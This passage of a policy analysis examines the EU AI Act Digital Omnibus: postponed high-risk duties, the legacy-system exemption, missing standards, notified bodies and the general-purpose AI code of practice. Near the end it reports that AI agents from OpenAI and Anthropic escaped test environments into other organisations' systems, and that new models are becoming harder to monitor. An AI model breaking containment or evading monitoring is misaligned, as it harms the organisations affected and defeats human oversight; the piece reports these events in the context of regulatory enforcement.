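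The lawmakers blamed other delays as well as late standards. Recital 2 describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to late standards and late national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment. Recital 40 lists standards, common specifications, alternative guidance and national authorities as late. In the lawmakers' view, these delays put the effective start of the duties at risk and could have raised costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. CEN and CENELEC were responsible only for the standards, and the Commission and the member states were responsible for the rest. The Commission and the member states, acting through the Council, therefore supported a postponement that they had helped to make necessary.

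### Systems sold before the deadline

The new dates also determine which systems never have to comply. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market or in use before its start date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the Act's prohibitions apply regardless. The original Act included this exemption, which the lawmakers call a grace period, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus ties the cut-off to the start of the high-risk duties. This makes it 16 months later for the listed uses and, on the natural reading, two years later for AI in regulated products, because the original cut-off for those products came a year before their duties began.

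Recital 39 makes the exemption much larger. EU product law normally applies to each item individually, so a washing machine that leaves the factory after new rules begin must meet them even if identical machines were on sale before. For high-risk AI, the exemption depends on when the provider first sold or put into service one unit of the same "type and model". Later units can stay on sale without new obligations or certification as long as the design stays the same.

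If the recruitment software company sells the first copy of a new product to an employer in Lyon in November 2027, it can still be selling that product, unchanged, to hundreds of other employers in 2035. It needs no conformity assessment under the Act, and it need not meet the requirements on risk management, data quality or accuracy. The high-risk duties apply to new products from 2 December 2027, so a rival that launches an almost identical product on 3 December has to meet all of them. The name "grace period" is somewhat misleading, because the exemption has no end date for private customers.

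A significant change to the system's design ends the exemption. The provider must then comply with all the rules for high-risk systems, including the conformity assessment. Recital 177 of the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent to "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. This definition fits older products badly because they never had a first conformity assessment under the Act. The company would very probably lose the exemption if it replaced its ranking model with one that works on different principles, but would keep it if it only corrected a spelling mistake on the results page. Retraining the same model every few months on new applications is harder to classify. The Commission plans to issue guidelines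 on substantial modification, which may settle such cases.

The rules are stricter for systems intended for use by public authorities. Both the provider and the authority must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change. If the company had sold its software to a city's employment office in November 2027, the exemption would have lasted about two years and eight months. The Omnibus did not change the 2030 date, so the later start of the obligations shortens the exemption for public bodies.

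The argument for such an exemption is that companies should not have to withdraw or rebuild a product that was lawful when they launched it. But the exemption also gives companies a reason to make a first sale before the cut-off, even a token one, and then avoid changing the design. A company that finds its software treats older applicants unfairly may hesitate to redesign it if doing so would make the whole Act apply. The exemption will probably matter only briefly for software built on fast-changing AI models, because customers won't want a 2027 design for long. It may matter for much longer for AI inside industrial or medical equipment, which manufacturers sell in the same form for years.

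### The case for waiting, and what it leaves out

Industry argued that companies should not face duties before they have usable guidance on how to meet them. *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, says businesses were worried about August 2026 because standards and technical guidelines were lacking. *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, attributes the amendments to "sustained industry pressure" and to doubts that the EU would publish its guidance in time. National governments, at least collectively, also accepted industry's argument when the Council backed the delay.

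If the recruitment company had to choose its own measure of accuracy in August 2026, a standard might appear a year later with a different one, and the company would have to pay for its testing twice. Recital 40 adds the risk that authorities in different countries would interpret the same words differently. A small provider selling in ten member states could then satisfy the authorities in only some of them.

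Companies could, however, have started much of the work without a standard, because the text of the requirements had been public since July 2024. A competent provider can use the text of the law to keep logs, document a system and work out whom it might harm, if imperfectly. Lawmakers could also have kept the duties and softened the penalties. The AI Act did this for general-purpose AI models, whose providers had duties from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them. A similar year without fines for high-risk systems would have allowed for honest mistakes while still requiring companies to start.

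A year without fines would have done little for a company selling facial recognition for railway stations, which would still have needed a notified body to assess its system. But for most of the listed high-risk uses, providers assess their own systems, and for them a year without fines looks like a better compromise than postponing all the obligations.

### The data protection authorities' objection

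The most detailed official criticism came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, the two bodies supported the general aim of making the AI Act easier to apply and conceded that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. They were still "sincerely concerned" about fundamental rights, given how fast AI was changing.

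The two bodies warned that a movable deadline might undermine legal certainty. Lawmakers addressed this concern, though industry had asked for the same thing. The two bodies also noted that a later cut-off would let more products qualify for the exemption for existing, or "legacy", systems, and recalled that they had opposed any such exemption in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Finally, they asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some obligations, such as those on transparency, because the duties in the three sections differ so much in nature.

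Had the obligations applied from August 2026, people would arguably have gained less from them than the date implies. In some countries, the authorities responsible for enforcement were not ready. Providers would have had to guess what the obligations meant, and a poorly understood obligation may produce more paperwork than safety. Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, continue to apply in the meantime.

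This reply is a reasonable answer to the complaint about 16 lost months, but not to the point about legacy systems, where the loss has no fixed end. A product first sold in November 2027 can stay outside the requirements long after every authority is in place and every standard is finished. The reply also does not explain why lawmakers postponed duties that need no technical standard. They could have kept the original date for the classification rules and the duty to inform people, and postponed the rest. Organisations would still have needed to know which systems counted as high-risk. That is not always obvious, but there is little doubt about recruitment software that ranks applicants. The recitals give no reason for treating all these duties alike.

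The lawmakers did follow several of the two bodies' other recommendations. They restored a simplified duty to register systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk category, and they allowed the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias only where strictly necessary. Concerns about rights extended beyond data protection. European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that most stakeholders welcomed the EU's digital package, but that the omnibus raised concerns about whether the rules could be simplified while still protecting fundamental rights. It also saw a risk that the omnibus would upset the "fragile equilibrium" negotiators had reached when they first agreed the Act.

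### Did the delay fix anything?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems in particular. She considers the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time. She sees the Omnibus as a missed opportunity to change the requirements themselves, whereas the data protection authorities wanted those requirements to apply sooner.

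The Omnibus makes some substantive changes as well as postponing obligations. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI that only assists users or improves performance does not become high-risk merely because it is part of a regulated product, provided that a malfunction would not endanger anyone. It also moves machinery largely out of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where an existing product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can drop the overlapping AI duties. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simpler quality management system. For a manufacturer in one of these groups, these changes could matter more than the extra year.

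Raposo's criticism is stronger on the causes of the delay. None of the recitals describes a change in how CEN and CENELEC write standards, or in the strict conditions for common specifications. Recital 21 gives the standards bodies more work, since the Commission is to request further standards, built on the AI ones, for companies that have to follow both the AI Act and a product law. The Omnibus tries to relieve the shortage of notified bodies. An organisation can seek designation under the AI Act and a product law with a single application, and bodies already approved under product laws may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. But that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin, so manufacturers who want to use the arrangement will have to apply early.

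Whether the delay succeeds therefore depends largely on work outside the Omnibus, above all on how quickly the remaining standards arrive. The Regulation contains no mechanism for a further postponement, so if the standards are still incomplete in late 2027, lawmakers will need another amending law to move the date again. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose the next amendment by about the end of March 2027.

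## Who supplies the missing detail for high-risk systems

In late 2026, a company preparing recruitment software for the December 2027 deadline has one cited standard to follow, EN 18286 on quality management. For accuracy, bias, logging and most other matters in Articles 9 to 15, it has to find the detail elsewhere. The Commission, national authorities, international standards bodies, certifiers and law firms all offer some.

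CEN's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lets a provider show compliance through cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own method from an in-depth risk assessment. Such a company must record which requirements the cited standards do not fully cover, justify the measures it chose instead, and hold objective evidence that the system meets every requirement. Almost none of the material now available gives providers a presumption of conformity, so it is useful mainly as support for that justification.

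### Late guidelines from the Commission

A company first has to know whether its system is high-risk. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on this, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. Its three parts cover general principles, regulated products and the listed uses, with examples of systems that do and do not count as high-risk. The consultation was due to close on 23 June (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended it by a month and promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December 2026 the draft still appeared to be the only version.

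The final guidelines will also have to reflect two changes made by the Omnibus. The Commission published the draft twelve days after negotiators had agreed the Omnibus, but two months before it became law. The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. It also added that AI in a product does not become high-risk if the product needs outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

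The first part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, writes that they stay non-binding "until the Court of Justice affirms them". This is slightly misleading, because even then only the judgment would be binding.

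The Commission's guidelines will still matter in practice. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* expects national authorities to follow them, and Article 99 tells member states to take Commission guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties. The Commission also enforces the rules itself for some systems, because its AI Office supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. If a company sells a recruitment tool built on its own large language model, the AI Office would find it awkward to fine the company for following the Commission's guidelines.

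Classification guidelines only tell a company whether the duties apply. Guidance on how to meet them is to follow, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported. The amended Act provides for several such documents:

| Document | Subject | Deadline in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on the requirements | Articles 8 to 15, responsibilities in the supply chain, and deployers' duties | None |
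| Guidelines on regulated products | Combining AI Act procedures with those of product laws | 1 August 2027 |
| Post-market monitoring guidance and template | Tracking a system after sale | 2 September 2027 |
| Guidelines on simplified quality management | Small and medium-sized companies | None |
| Simplified documentation form | Smaller companies | None |
| Questionnaire on fundamental rights | Impact assessments by certain deployers | None |

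The document that providers need most, on the requirements themselves, has no deadline. For post-market monitoring, the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due nineteen months later and only three months before the duties begin for recruitment software. They said the change would give providers more flexibility.

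Two of the documents carry more legal weight than ordinary guidance. Notified bodies must accept the simplified documentation form, so they cannot require a small company that uses it to write a longer file.

The questionnaire supports Article 27, which requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. A city employment office that wants to rank jobseekers with AI would have to set out who could suffer harm and what it would do if that happened. The AI Office must develop the questionnaire template, including an automated tool, and the Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments. Deployers must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, so they can't follow the procedure as written without it. The questionnaire can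 only organise the assessment, and the employment office still has to judge whether a given error rate is acceptable.

### Why there are no common specifications

Common specifications, the technical rules the Commission can issue itself, would be the best substitute because they bring the presumption of conformity. Euronews reported in 2025 that the Commission was ready to step in if the standards were late. But in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still listed common specifications among the things that were late.

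Part of the reason is legal. Under Article 41, the Commission cannot act on missed deadlines alone if a suitable standard is on its way, and CEN and CENELEC had promised the key standards for the last quarter of 2026. If the six most delayed drafts are still unfinished when that quarter ends, the Commission will have a much stronger case for acting.

There are probably practical reasons too. The Commission would need many of the same experts, and it has no quicker way to settle how to test recruitment software for bias. Its rules would be only temporary, and the postponement made the problem less urgent.

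For cybersecurity, lawmakers have provided a partial alternative to the missing standards. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, and meets that law's essential requirements, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule doesn't cover the accuracy and robustness requirements in the same article of the AI Act.

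### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

The international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits an organisation uses to govern how it develops and uses AI. A company can pay an outside certifier to audit its system and issue a certificate. The standard was on sale long before EN 18286, so it was the obvious one to use.

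The standard has little legal value under the AI Act. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. It is also not part of the EU's harmonisation work. A certificate therefore brings no presumption of conformity and does not replace a conformity assessment.

The two standards differ most in what they mean by risk. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation judges against its own objectives. In the draft of EN 18286, CEN defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. If the recruitment software ranked applicants over 55 too low, a company judging this against its own objectives might rate it a minor risk if few customers would notice. Under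 the draft, the company would have to consider how many people lose out, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether those affected are especially vulnerable.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects individuals and society, so the contrast is easy to overstate. But the organisation uses the results in its own risk assessment and has more freedom to decide how much weight to give them.

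ISO/IEC 42001 also differs in scope, because it covers the organisation while the Act regulates each system. Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, compares the certificate to proof that "your house is well-managed", which leaves open whether the things built in the house are safe. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286*, a presentation for BSI's certification business, that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select which controls to apply, including those on data, whereas Article 17 requires testing procedures and data management for the systems a provider sells. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate and still have a poorly tested product.

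The gap is clearest after a system is on the market. Naderi and colleagues find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches the Act's duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. The comparison table in the draft of EN 18286 likewise shows no counterpart for the draft's clause on operation and control, which covers monitoring after sale and incident reports. The final edition still covers this subject, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026).

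The work of getting certified is still useful, though. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for documentation, management responsibility, planning, staff competence and internal review, and several clauses of EN 18286 are adapted directly from ISO/IEC 42001. A certified company has much of the organisational side in place, but much less of what an authority would want to see about a particular recruitment tool.

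### Drafts, national guides and sandboxes

Some companies start from European drafts. In *Building EU AI Act Compliance with prEN 18286 and ISO 42001*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, presented the draft of EN 18286 as an emerging way to demonstrate compliance. A draft has no legal effect, but it shows what its drafters consider necessary, and starting from the draft of EN 18286 proved worthwhile within a year.

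The draft's Annex ZA lists the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation, as well as Article 17. If the final annex kept the Article 11(1) entry, the standard's presumption covers at least that requirement.

Early users of the draft risk changes to its text. The draft defined "provider" broadly, but a later version included a note that, as Naderi and colleagues read it, limits the term to providers of high-risk systems. If a company with a low-risk chatbot had adopted the draft, many of its clauses would no longer have been very relevant to that company. The draft also depended on other unfinished texts. It took its definitions of harm and risk from the draft on risk management, and it referred to the second part of prEN 18229 for methods of testing accuracy, so a company that followed it closely would have had a procedure for testing accuracy before the test methods were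 ready.

National authorities can also give guidance. Under the amended Article 70, they must consult the relevant regulators, as appropriate, if the guidance touches on areas covered by other EU laws. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published practical guides to the high-risk requirements, which grew out of a pilot with companies. Such guides can be more concrete than the Act and easier to revise than a standard. But they create no presumption of conformity, and a German authority does not have to accept a Spanish authority's view of what level of accuracy is adequate. If national guides disagree, even good ones could make compliance harder for a company that sells in ten countries.

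A regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, offers firmer protection. Authorities cannot fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must also take the sandbox's exit report positively into account. The company gets answers about its own product, which a general guide cannot provide. But the Omnibus extended the deadline for member states to have a sandbox running by a year, to 2 August 2027. That is four months before the duties begin for the listed uses, and each sandbox can admit only a limited number of companies.

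### Advice from companies that sell compliance

Much of the remaining guidance comes from businesses that earn money from it. *EN 18286* (2026), by the certification company SGS, presents the new standard as a valuable next step for organisations that already have ISO/IEC 42001. This advice is reasonable, but it also encourages those organisations to make a second purchase.

The BSI presentation shows why the commercial interest matters. Naderi and colleagues were careful to tell their audience in July 2026 that EN 18286 was not yet cited, and that companies without high-risk systems could not use it as proof of regulatory conformity. But their slide promoting BSI's testing service describes "any provider or deployer of high-risk AI systems" as needing an outside conformity assessment. That is wrong, because providers of recruitment software, for example, assess their own systems. Deployers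 do not have to carry out conformity assessments unless they become providers themselves. Recital 20 of the Omnibus adds that a regulated product with high-risk AI does not automatically need a notified body to take part in its assessment.

The same presentation describes "EN 18286 certification" as one possible route to presumed conformity. Under the Act, the presumption comes from conforming to a cited standard. A certificate may be good evidence of conformity, but the recruitment company does not need to buy one.

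Law firms also have an interest in caution. Gowling WLG calls using the draft classification guidelines as a roadmap "the only sensible approach for most businesses". This is sound for a company whose product closely matches one of the examples, but a company near the boundary may be wiser to wait for the final text before making expensive changes. None of this advice shows how many companies follow drafts, buy certificates or wait.

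### Are there enough notified bodies?

Someone also has to judge whether a substitute for a missing standard is good enough. For recruitment software, the provider judges first, and an authority may review that judgment later. For facial recognition in railway stations, a notified body decides until the standards are complete.

National arrangements for conformity assessment were already late when the European Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to introduce a list of codes. Authorities must now use these codes to describe what each body may assess. A body that wants to examine face recognition needs the code for remote biometric identification, and can combine it with one for AI that processes images and video. Another code covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. The codes should help a provider find an assessor who understands its product, but authorities have been able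 to use them only since 27 July 2026. Pre-market conformity assessment was on the agenda when the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 17 September, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, so preparations were evidently still under way.

For regulated products, the Omnibus relies on existing bodies. A notified body that checks medical devices, for example, may assess the AI in them against the AI Act's requirements without waiting for a separate designation. This applies only if its existing approval included a check of its independence from providers, its professional competence and its staff's knowledge of the relevant AI. A body that has spent decades testing mechanical or electrical equipment may struggle to meet the last condition.

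It is not entirely clear how long this arrangement lasts. Recital 18 gives it 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43(3) sets no end date. The article instead requires these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, so a body that applied in time could arguably continue while the authorities consider its application. That reading is more practical, and a recital cannot override an article. Still, a manufacturer would be wise to ask its notified body early whether it intends to apply.

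The arrangement helps the facial recognition company only if its system is also part of a regulated product. When the AI Office supervises a system that needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment but must entrust the work to designated notified bodies, so having the Commission in charge does not help the company either.

### Borrowed standards for machinery

Machinery has its own solution. For example, an industrial robot may use AI to stop its arm when a worker comes too close. Under the Omnibus, the main AI requirements for such a machine will come from the Machinery Regulation. New requirements normally need new standards, so machine makers could have faced the same wait again.

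To prevent this, the European Parliament and Council let manufacturers use AI Act standards in the meantime. A high-risk AI system in a machine is presumed to conform with the machinery law's AI requirements if it follows the relevant AI Act standards, until the Commission cites machinery standards on AI or adopts common specifications. The robot's manufacturer could then use the future AI Act standard on robustness without waiting for a robot-specific version.

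The weakness is that there was only one cited standard to borrow in October 2026. On quality management, though, following EN 18286 may give the robot manufacturer firmer protection than the recruitment company, even though CEN and CENELEC wrote the standard for providers like the recruitment company. The presumption of conformity with Article 17 is in doubt under the AI Act. But the Commission must reflect that article in the machinery law's essential requirements, and the borrowed presumption applies directly to those requirements.

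The wording also leaves open when the borrowing stops. If the first machinery standard on AI covers only human oversight, for example, the manufacturer will want to keep using the AI Act standards for everything else. The lawmakers probably intended that, but the text refers only to the time when standards for high-risk AI systems in machinery are available and does not mention partial coverage.

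## Codes of practice for general-purpose models and AI-generated content

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but there is no European standard for how to meet them. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. Article 56 of the Act instead provides for a code of practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply.

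### Duties that did not depend on standards

For general-purpose models, lawmakers expected a code first and standards later, if at all. Under a recital of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. If a suitable harmonised standard appears later, providers that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Providers that use neither can demonstrate compliance through "alternative adequate means".

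The Commission could also issue binding common rules itself if nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) found the code inadequate, according to a presentation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). This power was much easier to use than the one for high-risk systems, because the Commission did not have to show that no standard was on its way.

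The code of practice for general-purpose models was also late, but only by ten weeks. It was due by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 July (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* attributes the delay to "substantive disagreements between stakeholders". Companies that had expected three months to study the text had 23 days before their duties began.

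Lawmakers did not move the date. The original Act already gave companies some leeway at the start, because the European Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The Commission also accepted that companies signing the code might need time to carry out some measures, such as those on cybersecurity.

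### Thirteen experts and nine months

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, 13 of them according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The AI Office consulted more than 1,400 stakeholders, according to Deloitte. The experts published several drafts and collected comments on each from companies, civil society and researchers.

Drafting the code took about nine months, judging by the chairs and vice-chairs' statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web version of that part of the code. A small group decided what to write after hearing from everyone else. A company that disliked a draft could argue against it and perhaps slow it down, but had no vote. In JTC 21, the committee writing the high-risk standards, participants write the text themselves and national bodies vote on it.

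The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, who must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. These are the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.

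The chairs wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these extra duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold. Without an update, rules written for a few rich companies could apply to much smaller ones, although the chapter allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized providers.

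### What the safety chapter requires

A provider that signs the chapter first writes a safety and security framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and notify the AI Office of it.

Suppose a developer expects its next model to be good at finding security flaws in software. In the framework, it would define levels of risk from that ability and describe the protections each level calls for. It would also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level reached so far. During training it would run quick, often automated, tests at set points. Before release it would do a fuller assessment, identifying the risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it would add protections and repeat the assessment.

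*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples of protections. A developer could filter the model's training data, train it to refuse certain requests, monitor what people ask of it, or initially limit access to vetted users.

The developer chooses the levels and decides what counts as acceptable. It has to justify both, but the chapter does not set a limit on acceptable risk. A provider of recruitment software faces much the same difficulty with the "appropriate level" of accuracy in Article 15, but a model developer has a detailed procedure for deciding, and an authority can check whether the developer followed it.

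CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if companies widely adopt the code.

### Who inside the company is responsible

Commitment 8 covers who manages systemic risk inside the company. Its first measure requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.

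In a large AI company, a board committee could handle oversight. The head of research, whose teams build the model, could own the risk, which means managing it day to day. A chief risk officer who is not responsible for launching products could support and monitor that work. Internal auditors could provide assurance by checking whether the whole arrangement works and reporting to the board. Without a division like this, the person who most wants to release a model may also decide whether it is safe enough.

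The second measure requires the provider to give these people the staff, money, information and computing power they need. Without computing power, a monitoring team cannot run its own tests on a large model. The third requires a healthy "risk culture", so that the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. This is much harder to check than an organisation chart. The provider must describe in its framework how it has allocated the responsibilities, so the AI Office can at least compare that description with what happens in practice.

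This is far more specific than the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention risk owners or internal assurance. Although the code arrived early, it was still not specific enough. The Commission published its report on how to interpret Commitment 8 on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code. By then the duties had applied for over a year and the Commission could already impose fines. The report finds that the first measure needs clarification most and offers providers a checklist for it.

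### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, and the Commission does not explain why the number is lower. A joint taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to ensure that they apply the code consistently.

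Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Commitment 8 partly supports the complaint, because it addresses how a company divides risk management among its executives, and the Act does not. But any text that explains how to meet a general duty will be more detailed than the duty, and a company that dislikes this way of complying can choose another. Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed.

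The list also lacks the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the code only partly meets CSET's condition of wide adoption. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least the safety chapter, but people in the EU can use powerful models from companies that haven't signed it.

### What following the code is worth

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories can therefore rely on it when dealing with the AI Office. The Commission says this will give them less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way.

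Following the code of practice does not give a provider the presumption of conformity. Under Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, codes "have limited legal effect" and do not grant the presumption. The code also includes a statement, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article, directly contradicts the recital by describing compliance with the code as providing "a presumption of conformity".

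| | General-purpose AI code | Cited harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | Experts in a European standards body |
| Who approves it | The Commission and the AI Board assess whether it is adequate | National standards organisations normally vote, then the Commission assesses and cites it |
| Is it compulsory? | No | No |
| Legal effect | Providers can rely on it to show compliance | Authorities must presume compliance unless someone shows otherwise |
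| Time taken | About nine months of drafting | About three years and five months from request to citation, for EN 18286 |

Suppose a developer follows Commitment 8 closely and the AI Office still thinks the developer's risk managers have too little power to delay a release. If a cited standard had prescribed the same arrangement, the AI Office would have to prove that the arrangement fell short of the Act. The code gives the developer a good argument but not that protection. The difference is probably smaller in practice than it looks, because the AI Office is unlikely to penalise a company for following a text the Commission has called adequate.

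Under the original Article 56(6), reproduced on the legal website SpringLex (2024), the Commission could approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying a law, and give it "general validity within the Union". The European Parliament and Council removed that power in the Omnibus. They reasoned that codes have little legal effect, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. This reasoning is a little circular, because formal approval might have given a code more effect. Existing signatories lose little, since they can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

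A code can also influence companies that never signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the office expects providers to have either signed the code or complied with "its three chapters another way". If he is right, Meta, which rejected the code, will still have to explain its compliance by reference to it.

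### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

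By then the Commission had specific events to ask about. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

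Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*) could not independently verify. The European Commission has since confirmed the requests. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, it had asked the two companies about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed afterwards. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement, contributed some of the questions. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

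It is uncertain whether the Commission could punish either company for these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The exemption applies to work on a model before it goes on the market, so the answer may depend on which models were involved and whether they were already on the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use.

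The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. But a voluntary commitment cannot expand the Commission's legal powers. If the lawyers are right, the code requires more care during testing than the Commission can enforce, which would also partly support Meta's complaint.

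### The problem of self-declaration

In November 2026 three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter calling for full enforcement of the rules on advanced AI. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in tests. They also wanted the Commission to go beyond asking questions and, if necessary, impose fines and remove models from the market.

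The criticism is largely fair. A developer defines its own risk levels, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. The chapter provides for independent outside evaluation, and the Commission can demand access to a model and test it, but the Commission needs staff who can do that. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the unit had 38 in July 2026, out of 145 in the whole office. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the AI Office's new enforcement tasks, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have about three-quarters of the staff the chairs recommended.

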